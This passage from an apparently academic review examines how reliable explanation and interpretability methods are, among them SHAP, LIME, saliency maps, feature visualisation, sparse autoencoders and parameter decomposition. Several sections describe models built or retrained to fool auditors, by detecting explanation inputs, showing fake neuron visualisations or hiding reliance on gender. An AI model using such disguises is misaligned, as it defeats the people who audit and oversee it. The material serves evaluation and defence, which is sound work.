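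Suppose the speech is 1 and the noise is 3, so $x_1=4$, $x_2=3$ and the output is 1, and suppose all the averages are 0. The gradient is $(1,-1)$. Interventional SHAP gives the first microphone a score of 4 and the second −3. If speech and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the conditional version gives 1.5 and −0.5, so the suppressor's score is smaller but still not zero. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also give weight to suppressors.

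All these numbers are correct. If the second microphone recorded silence, the output would be 4 instead of 1. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the second microphone picks up speech. A biologist looking for signs of a disease could make a similar mistake and start investigating a suppressor. An auditor who sees a high score for gender may infer that the model discriminates, when the model may be using gender to remove a difference between men and women from some other measurement.

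It isn't clear what it means for this model to "use" $x_2$. When the traffic gets louder, both recordings change and the output stays the same. The output is statistically independent of $x_2$, and would change only if someone altered the second recording and left the first alone.

Using readable models, as Rudin recommends, does not prevent this misreading. Anyone can follow $x_1-x_2$, but a reader who doesn't know how the two features are related will misunderstand its weights as easily as a SHAP score. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general.

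They blame researchers' habit of inventing an explanation algorithm and then looking for uses for it. They complain that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition. They want researchers to start from what a particular user needs to know, state it formally, design a method for it, and test the method on data where the right answer is known. Until that happens, they consider it premature to work on making explanations more robust.

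This seems right, since a perfectly stable answer to the wrong question has little value. Their minimum requirement, that an important feature must be statistically associated with the target, is more doubtful. It suits the biologist, but a technician who wants to know what happens if the second microphone breaks needs to know that its weight is −1. The requirement would also exclude features that are informative only in combination, if it is applied to one feature at a time. For example, if an alarm should sound when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, neither switch alone is associated with the alarm, even though the two together determine it.

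### Watermarks that attract attention whether or not they matter

In one of the best-known successes of explanation methods, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a network that told horses from cars. LRP passes a network's output score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, so LRP seemed to have exposed a shortcut.

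Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the methods would have highlighted the watermark anyway. The paper shares several authors with Haufe and colleagues' paper, so it isn't independent support for their position. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, in another half of each did, and in the third none did.

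The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They gave a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time when watermarks were equally common in both classes. If attributions reveal shortcuts, they should have assigned the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

All five methods tested, including integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP, gave the pixels of a watermarked area about twice the average importance, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that importance, and whether the watermark had been a useful or irrelevant clue in training explained at most 3%. Storing dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones reversed the effect for some methods, so that a watermark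 lowered the importance of its area. Kindermans and colleagues had found the same problem with image formats.

The experiment by Clark and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the methods respond mainly to whatever stands out in a picture, largely independently of the model. They kept only the size of each score and discarded its sign, although the sign is what changed most in integrated gradients when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. They did not test gradient saliency or GradCAM, the methods that had passed the randomisation tests, and they used one type of network with default settings.

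Watermarks can also affect networks trained without them. Those networks' accuracy fell from 90% to 87% when half the test pictures had watermarks, so highlighting the watermark was not entirely wrong. But the experiment does show that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut, and most people would use such a map to find shortcuts.

A developer who sees the watermark highlighted may try to train the network until the explanation moves to the animal. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this kind of training in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using images with artificial shortcuts. Penalising explanations that fell outside the object raised the object's average share of the importance by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points where the shortcut could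 be separated from the object. So a well-meaning developer can end up with a model that still relies on a shortcut but has an innocent-looking explanation, much like the models Slack and colleagues built on purpose.

### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study what a user can infer from a correct score. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction being explained. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but the plain gradient is not complete.

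Suppose the user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. Two models with a single feature show the difficulty:

$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\min(3x,\;2-x)$$

The reference is $x=0$, where both models return 0, and the case to explain is $x=1$, where both return 1. Completeness therefore requires a score of 1 for each model. But at $x=1$, a small increase in the feature raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers that of $f_B$. The output of $f_B$ rises steeply to 1.5 at $x=0.5$ and is falling by $x=1$.

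Interpreting the score differently doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that on seeing a score of 1, the user answers "falling" with probability $p$. She is then right about $f_B$ with probability $p$ and right about $f_A$ with probability $1-p$. These probabilities always add up to 1, just as they would if she tossed a coin. The example extends to models with more features because, by linearity, adding separate functions of other features leaves this feature's score unchanged.

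The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the reference dataset contains values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also include bent functions like $f_B$, which ordinary ReLU networks can reproduce exactly. The theorem does not hold for linear models, because they cannot bend between the reference and the case.

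Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem concerns features with more than a few possible values, so it does not strictly cover that study, where a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But they show that inferring no effect from a score of zero is unsafe, and the study relies on that inference.

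"No better than guessing" here refers to the worst model in the class. The methods might still work well most of the time for someone whose models are all fairly smooth. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods also do badly on average, for random polynomials and on eight standard datasets.

They recommend running the model more often. At $x=0.9$ and $x=1.1$, $f_A$ returns 0.9 and 1.1, while $f_B$ returns 1.1 and 0.9, so two runs are enough to tell them apart. When features are correlated, changing only one creates an off-distribution input, so the result may have little bearing on real cases, but interventional SHAP has the same drawback.

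*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and the next run may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between runs, while one that stays the same is wrong about one of the models or leaves the two features tied.

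### Choosing the score that favours a method

Researchers usually compare explanation methods by scoring them, and most of these scores measure faithfulness by deletion. Software replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, then the next highest, and so on, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. A faster fall means a higher score. In the example of the two microphones, a method scores higher if it assigns importance to the suppressor, $x_2$, because deleting $x_2$ makes the prediction worse.

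Someone has to decide how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the attributions first. Wickstrøm and colleagues collected common choices from the literature, which gave 18 combinations, and searched for the combination that most favoured a given method. The table shows their results for 500 small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a row.

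| Settings | LRP | Gradient saliency | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Each method can come first, although SHAP's lead over saliency in the last row is small. On ImageNet, saliency stayed ahead in every setting Wickstrøm and colleagues tried, so changing the settings doesn't always change the winner. They propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. LRP then came slightly ahead of SHAP over all four datasets, but the results varied too much between settings to safely call it the winner. Someone also has to decide which combinations are reasonable.

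A flawed evaluation can also make methods look worse than they are. Deleting pixels produces strange images, so a procedure called ROAR retrains the network on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. Its developers reported that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this result to pixels with large negative scores, which often carry a lot of information about the object. ROAR leaves these pixels in place because it deletes the highest scores first. In one example with integrated gradients, the explanations had picked out informative features, since a network retrained on the top-ranked tenth of the features was over 20% more accurate than one retrained on the bottom tenth.

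### How far the partial-description reply stretches

Freiesleben and König can accept the suppressor example without changing their position. The second microphone's score of −3 correctly describes the model, and anyone who takes it to describe speech is misreading it. The score of 1 that $f_A$ and $f_B$ share also correctly gives the difference from the reference, and any error again comes from misreading it.

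But Bilodeau and colleagues show that better instructions would not prevent some misreadings, because the score lacks the information needed to answer the question. A bank that wants to tell applicants whether a higher income would improve their chances has to use something other than SHAP, however well its staff understand it. The reply still holds, but the defender has to give up some of the uses for which people adopted the method.

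When guided backpropagation produces the same map of a picture for a trained and an untrained network, the map doesn't describe anything the network learned. It arguably describes the picture and the network's architecture, and Adebayo and colleagues allow that this may sometimes be useful. But it doesn't explain why this particular trained model gave its answer, which is what people use the method to find out. Freiesleben and König's own demand that every method have a purpose therefore counts against using it on such pictures.

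To show that a method serves its purpose, its defenders need evidence that doesn't depend on a flexible score. If they say the method reveals shortcuts, they can train some networks with a shortcut and some without, as Clark and colleagues did, and check whether people who see only the explanations can tell which is which.

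## Robustness as a requirement for explanations of a network's internals

Saliency maps and SHAP scores relate a prediction to the input. Other methods describe parts inside the network, such as a neuron, a pattern of activity across many neurons, or a group of weights. Many researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, hope to explain the whole network by combining descriptions of its parts. That would require the descriptions to be correct together as well as individually.

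### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what one unit in an image network responds to. The software starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit's activation as high as possible. If the result looks like feathers, a researcher may conclude that the unit detects feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks for which this conclusion is false. They replaced the feather unit in the classifier Inception-V1 with a small circuit. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation, with 99.49% accuracy. For photographs the circuit passes on the output of the feather unit, and for synthetic images it passes on the output of a donut unit. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in ordinary use, but its visualisation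 shows a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

This is much like the disguise that Slack and colleagues used against LIME, but with synthetic images in place of altered copies of real records. The manipulation requires control over the model, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible. They were more interested in whether something similar happens in networks that nobody has manipulated.

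To find out, they compared how an ordinary Inception-V1 processes photographs of a class, such as cats, with how it processes the visualisation of its cat unit. A score of 1 means that the visualisation and a cat photograph activate a layer's units as similarly as two cat photographs do, and 0 means no more similarly than photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A low score is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to simple textures, but more troubling in the middle ones, where researchers believe that units respond to parts of objects. A low score there suggests that the visualisation activates the cat unit by a different route than photographs of cats do.

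These pictures also have a mathematical limit, because even a perfect visualisation shows only the inputs at which a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and very different functions can share those inputs. Between 0 and 1, both $x$ and $x^{20}$ are lowest at 0 and highest at 1. At 0.9, the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12, so a user who knows only the extremes can't tell whether the activation there is nearer its maximum or its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem remains even if the user knows that the function always increases. The result is similar to the one Bilodeau proved about SHAP scores.

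Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploration, but not for confirmation, and recommend always combining it with other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit. For example, a visualisation that shows feathers is a good reason to test the unit on photographs of feathers. They reject proposals to use the method to audit a model that someone else has trained.

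### Features that come and go with the wording

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for patterns across neurons instead. At each layer, a language model represents a text as lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts such a list $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original from it:

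$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ sets low entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at texts that activate it. They can then treat the active features as a list of the concepts the model is representing.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the list of a text's most active features survives replacing one word with a synonym. Across five combinations of language model and autoencoder, on average only 66% to 73% of the features stayed on the list, but the five strongest never switched off. Ordinary rewording is therefore fairly unlikely to mislead a reader who looks only at the strongest features, but it can mislead one who compares whole lists. When Li and colleagues searched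 for the most damaging single-word replacement instead of using a synonym, only 20% to 30% of the features remained.

One cause is that many autoencoders keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a small change in the scores can then alter which features remain active. With two features and $k=1$, scores like those of the two tissue scans would activate different features.

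Some of the change may be legitimate, since a synonym rarely means exactly the same thing, and a feature may track a particular word. Li and colleagues tried to rule out that the language model was representing the text differently. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to recognise broad concepts, such as whether a headline was about business. After the damaging one-word changes, the classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This shows that the activations still encoded the broad subject, but finer distinctions could have changed, and the features may have correctly reflected those changes.

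For each feature, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) collects 15 passages that activate it, has a language model write similar ones, and counts how many of the new passages also activate it. Some features with a clear theme responded to only a modest share of new passages on that theme. Their labels may correctly describe when the features are active, but an inactive feature doesn't show that the theme is absent.

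Li and colleagues conclude that these features might be ill-suited to monitoring models without further processing, but add that this is not "a verdict against SAEs". They suggest using the same tests to filter out unreliable features.

### Splitting the weights into parts

A sparse autoencoder describes the results of a network's computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead decompose the weights that perform the computation, and they count a description of those weights as correct only if it is robust. They tested their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

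The weights form matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The method writes every matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

In each subcomponent, $V_c$ measures how strongly a pattern is present in the input, and the subcomponent adds the pattern $U_c$ to the output in proportion to that strength. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

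A second network then gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token (a word or piece of a word). An importance of 0 means the model doesn't need the subcomponent there. Training pushes as many values as possible towards 0 to keep the description of each prediction short. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list for this second network imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as in the model under study. Nobody can check the importance values by reading those weights, so the method has to test whether the subcomponents marked as unused really are.

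For the test, the software multiplies each subcomponent by a factor

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

and runs the model with the altered weights. If $g=1$, the factor is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If $g=0$, the factor equals $r$, so the software can keep the subcomponent, remove it, or remove part of it. The obvious test would set every $r$ to 0 and remove all the unused subcomponents at once. Bushnaq and colleagues demand that the output stay about the same for *every* choice of $r$. Since no one can try them all, they train the decomposition on random choices and on choices that a search algorithm has found to do the most damage.

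Suppose three subcomponents contribute 5, 3 and −3 to a score, for a total of 5. Removing the last two together leaves the score at 5, so they look unused. But removing only the −3 raises it to 8. The stricter test also removes them separately, so it counts both as used.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition that passes the obvious test perfectly but is worthless. It gives each training text its own invented component, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is declared the only one in use there. Making this lookup table requires no knowledge of the model's internals. For example, suppose the model multiplies its input by 2. The table has a component with weight 2 for the input 1, another with weight 2 for the input 3, and a remainder of −2 so that the weights sum to 2. Each component gives the right answer for its own input, but the two together multiply by 4.

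The stricter test excludes such tables. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of components in use on the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Keeping the members of $S_2$ while explaining $x_1$ is one of the choices of $r$ that the test allows, so a decomposition that passes satisfies

$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)$$

If the explanations for two inputs are robust, they can be combined into one set that accounts for both inputs. Without robustness, adding the second explanation could make the first one false. In principle, researchers could keep combining robust explanations, moving from single sentences to kinds of sentence and eventually to the whole model.

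### A princess, a bracket and the missing parts

The software divided the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which only about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at any one token. With the others removed at random, its prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.71 to 2.84. Removing every subcomponent with an importance of 0 raised the error to 2.94, the original model's error after about 12% of its training. So the short descriptions leave out much of what the model learned.

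One of the test sentences was "The princess lost her crown." The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction, first by removing everything else and then by also requiring robustness. The table gives the probability of "her" under three kinds of removal.

| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed to do the most damage |
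|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without the robustness requirement | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with it | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents have a simple interpretation. Four carry the information that the princess is female forward to "lost", and two detect the verb and signal that a pronoun may follow. The same set also works for "The lady lost her crown." But it makes "her" more likely than the full model does, because it leaves out the subcomponents that favour other words. When some of those are restored without the ones that normally balance them, the probability of "her" falls sharply.

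In the second case, the model has to close an angle bracket, and the description of its prediction can be checked against the original model. The prediction involves three attention layers, which move information between tokens. Removing the subcomponents that carry the output of the first of these layers cut the probability of the bracket in the full model from 0.547 to 0.015, so they clearly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same subcomponents from their description. With all the supposedly unused parts absent, the probability stayed at about 1.000, which would suggest that this layer does nothing important. When the unused parts were instead removed in the most damaging way, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model. This is better evidence for the requirement than the collapse in the table, because the right answer is known from the full model,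 independently of the test.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a large share of published work identifying small subnetworks responsible for a behaviour has the same fault, since most of it doesn't test worst-case removals. They have good reason to suspect this, but their evidence comes from a few sentences and one small model, and they did not retest the published subnetworks. Robustness made the description more accurate but much harder to read, and they don't claim to understand all 150 subcomponents in the princess example.

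A decomposition that is robust to removal can use a stable number of subcomponents and still vary from one run to the next. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, the model used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, used more features whenever more were available. But repeating the decomposition from a different random start gave only partly similar subcomponents. The best matches had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical, compared with 0.81 for one type of transcoder with its usual training. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether a network has a single correct decomposition. For sparse autoencoders, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features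 that reappear from one training run to the next are easier to interpret.

### How much robustness is enough

The decomposition is far from fully robust, because removing some combinations of "unused" subcomponents can still wreck the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved when the search for damaging removals ran for longer. KL divergence is 0 if nothing changes, and a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320.

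They would like more robustness than this, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Their toy example is a network with more circuits than neurons that uses only a few circuits on any input. The idle circuits overlap with the active ones, and each adds a little noise. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either +0.001 or −0.001 at random to a signal of 1. The noise mostly cancels, and its typical total is about 0.1. But removing all the circuits that add a negative amount leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which together add about 5, five times the signal. Requiring complete robustness would therefore mean counting every idle circuit as used, which would rule out the short description that most people would consider right.

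To avoid this, when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search algorithm use the same removals for many texts. The noise differs from text to text, so a removal tuned to one text has little effect on the others, while a systematic fault in the decomposition shows up in all of them.

This still doesn't settle how much robustness to require, and Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no "fully satisfying answer". They propose asking which subcomponents people might realistically want to remove, and on which texts the edited model would then have to work. For example, someone may want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. The decomposition is good enough for this purpose if the edited model still behaves normally on other subjects, even if some combination of removals that no editor would choose would break the model.

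In their own modest attempt at editing, they altered one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional training on 947 examples achieved the same effect while disturbing other predictions less. With only 10 examples, conventional training disturbed other predictions more than the edit did. They admit that they picked a favourable task. Their proposal also doesn't yet specify how many search steps a decomposition should survive before someone uses it to edit a model.

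### When the description says that the rest is unused

In the princess example, the prediction changes while the explanation stays fixed, which is the reverse of what happens with fragile saliency maps. The removals that changed the prediction should have made no difference if the explanation were true, so failing this robustness test is evidence that the explanation is false.

Freiesleben and König's partial-description reply defends only part of the account with six subcomponents. Those six are enough to make "her" likely when everything else is removed, but the account's other claim, that the model doesn't use the rest, is false. A researcher would need that claim to be true to combine this account with others or to predict the effect of an edit. A saliency map doesn't imply anything about what can be removed, so its defenders can more easily say that it describes only one aspect of the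 model.

A critic could object that a network with an odd selection of its parts removed is as artificial as an input describing a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of work history, since no one trained the damaged network. This is a fair objection to counting every possible removal, but it has less force against removals that people intend to make, because an editor who deletes the biology subcomponents will actually use the resulting network. As with other methods, which tests count depends on the purpose of the explanation. Here, the description has to be true for the range of removals relevant to that purpose.

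Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the idle circuits in their toy case affect the output slightly, so a description that omits them is only "mostly mechanistically faithful". Such a description is an idealisation, like the pendulum formula, and its users need to know which parts they can remove, on what kinds of text, and how much the output is likely to change.

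## Whether several methods together are harder to fool than one

Freiesleben and König's case for keeping explanation methods depends heavily on their claim that you "won't be able to fool all techniques all the time." A very small model shows why this is plausible.

Suppose a lender's model has two features. Gender is $x_1$, with +1 for men and −1 for women, and home ownership is $x_2$, with +1 for owners and −1 for renters. All four combinations are equally common. The output is

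$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

and the lender approves an applicant if it is +1. The model therefore accepts men who own their homes and women who rent. The partial dependence plot for gender is flat at zero, because whichever gender we give everyone, half of the outputs are +1 and half are −1. The plot for home ownership is flat for the same reason. Comparing approval rates doesn't reveal anything either, because half of the men and half of the women get a loan.

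A counterfactual explanation does reveal the problem, because it shows that the lender refuses a woman who owns her home but would accept her if she were a man. SHAP also reveals it, giving each feature a score of −½ for her application.

Adding a second method doesn't always help, even with this model. A search for the nearest counterfactual usually returns only one change. If its distance measure gives more weight to a change in gender than to a change in home ownership, the result will be that the woman would have got the loan if she had been a renter. An examiner who saw this result beside a flat curve for gender could easily conclude that gender was irrelevant.

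### Disguises built for one method

The best direct evidence for Freiesleben and König comes from Slack and colleagues' experiments with disguised classifiers. Classifiers that hid their bias from LIME did not hide it from SHAP, and they found that those built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A likely reason is that a disguised classifier has to detect the artificial cases an explanation method generates, and the two methods generate different ones. In these experiments LIME added random noise to every feature, while SHAP replaced some of the features with values from its reference dataset. A classifier that detects one kind of artificial case may treat the other kind as real applicants and apply its biased rule to them.

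The two methods also fail at different points. Slack and colleagues varied how well the disguise recognised artificial cases, measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition and falls with missed cases and false alarms. LIME kept exposing the bias until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but much more gradually.

*SHLIME*, a 2025 paper from the University of Michigan, tries to combine these strengths. It repeats the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. It reports that the combined explanation stayed more than 80% accurate until the F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its accuracy declined gradually, as SHAP's does.

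This is weak evidence that the combination is hard to fool, because the disguises in the tests targeted LIME or SHAP alone. The researchers acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. Multiplying the scores is also a poor way to look for hidden bias, because a zero from either method makes the product zero. For the defendant whose LIME score for race fell from −0.42 to 0, the product is 0 whatever the SHAP score is. The researchers rejected a weighted average because it would lose information when the two methods diverge. But if the SHAP score for race had been −0.4, a simple average would still have shown −0.2.

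### Averaging several maps

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested averaging on the image network VGG-16. They rescaled the maps from gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation to the same total and took the mean. Their argument for doing so rests on an identity from statistics. If $E^*$ is the true score of a pixel, $E_j$ the score from method $j$, and $\bar E$ the mean over $J$ methods, then

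$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (E_j-E^*)^2=(\bar E-E^*)^2+\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (E_j-\bar E)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual methods. It equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread of the methods around that mean, so the mean's error is never larger than the average error. If the true score is 6 and three methods give 0, 3 and 6, their squared errors average 15, while the squared error of the mean is 9. The third method alone has no error. If all three methods give 0, the spread is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error. The identity also applies only if a pixel has one true score, which Biecek and Samek deny.

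In the experiments, an attacker altered images to make their maps resemble those of other images. The attacker knew the network and exactly which methods went into the mean, but could not change the network. The correlation between the map and the attacker's target rose by 0.74 to 0.82 for individual methods and by 0.54 for the mean. In a second test, the attacker tried to make the central part of each image look irrelevant. Individual methods kept between 1% and 6% of the importance they had originally placed there, and the mean kept 14%. The mean held up better, but a map that has lost 86% of the importance at its centre is still badly misleading.

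Part of the advantage may also come from a weaker attack. The images that Rieger and Hansen altered to fool the mean differed less from the originals than the images altered to fool any single method. They take this as further support for averaging, but it means the comparison was between changes of different sizes. One of the three methods they averaged was guided backpropagation. Its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so a third of the averaged map may have little to do with what the network learned.

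The attack worked much less well when the attacker did not know which explanation method the defender would use. An attack on guided backpropagation transferred poorly to layer-wise relevance propagation. So an examiner gains some protection by choosing her method after the image arrives. But Rieger and Hansen note that when other researchers changed a network's weights instead of its images, the manipulation carried over to every method they considered.

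### One network and six methods

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) tried to mislead several methods at once. They trained networks on four datasets, then trained them further so that a sensitive feature such as gender would appear unimportant. The table shows the results for gender in the Adult census dataset, averaged over ten networks. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least.

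| Method | Average rank before | Average rank after | People with gender in the top five, before | People with gender in the top five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 29 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |

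The networks' accuracy changed little, and the effect also held for people not in the training data. An examiner who ran all six methods would have found that they all showed gender hardly mattering, and averaging their results would not have helped.

The further training targeted only the gradient, yet the other five methods also came to give gender little importance. This makes sense because all six measure in some way how the output responds when the gender entry changes. LIME makes fairly large changes to the input, and it also showed little response, so the retrained networks probably did rely less on the gender entry itself. They could still treat men and women differently through features correlated with gender. Dimanov and colleagues checked six standard measures of fairness between groups and found no consistent change for better or worse, even though the explanations now looked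 innocuous.

A comparison of outcomes for men and women is therefore a better second check here than another attribution. For the model $x_1x_2$, SHAP was the better check because it exposed the use of gender even though the approval rates were equal. This supports Freiesleben and König's advice to look at different aspects of a model, but it also shows that six methods may cover only one aspect. Adding counterfactuals doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can manipulate those too, as *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) argues.

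Some deceptions escape any number of methods that only run the model. In the segregated city, a lender who uses race can program the model to answer as a postcode rule would for every applicant whose combination of race and postcode doesn't occur there. No method that only runs the model can then tell this lender from one who uses postcode. To catch this lender, "all techniques" would have to include reading the lender's code.

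### What a second and third method are worth

Suppose that each of three methods misses a hidden bias with probability 0.3. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability $0.3^3=0.027$. If anything that fools one method fools all three, the probability remains 0.3, and the second and third methods add nothing.

Real cases are likely to lie in between. Suppose that one lender in ten has a disguise that defeats all three methods, and that for the rest the methods fail independently, at a rate that keeps each method's overall chance of a miss at 0.3. That rate is $0.2/0.9\approx 0.22$, and the chance that all three miss is

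$$0.1+0.9\times 0.22^3\approx 0.11$$

Almost all of this comes from the shared disguise. More methods of the same kind could not bring it below 0.1, so an examiner would do better to look for a check that the disguise doesn't defeat. The numbers also change when the lender knows which methods the examiner will use. Slack and colleagues' results look like nearly independent failures because each disguise targeted one method, but a lender who expects both LIME and SHAP has a reason to prepare for both.

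The benefit also depends on how the examiner combines the results. Suppose each method wrongly flags an honest model with probability 0.1, and the errors are independent.

| The examiner objects if | Hidden bias goes unnoticed | She objects to an honest model |
|---|---|---|
| any method flags the model | 0.027 | 0.271 |
| at least two methods flag it | 0.216 | 0.028 |
| all three methods flag it | 0.657 | 0.001 |

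An examiner achieves the figure of 0.027 only if she investigates every flag, which means investigating more than a quarter of the honest lenders. Multiplying scores, as in *SHLIME*, works like the last rule, since both methods have to detect race.

The last rule also applies when a lender runs the three methods and shows only the result it likes best. The chance that at least one looks innocent is $1-0.7^3=0.657$. With ten independent explanations to choose from, it would be 0.97. In this case, having more methods makes it easier to mislead the examiner. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) proposes estimating this danger by computing how widely explanations can differ in the unfairness they show while still matching the model closely. If the range is wide, a single innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair.

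### When explanations disagree

In practice, people who use several methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. Nearly all accepted that the scores were not comparable, but they minded when the methods disagreed about which features ranked highest or about the direction of an effect. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

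Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed somewhat better on which five of the seven features were most important, but any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three. The methods disagreed severely on news articles, where in most comparisons fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both explanations. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

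Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of this. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, and for COMPAS they computed SHAP exactly, over all 128 subsets of the features.

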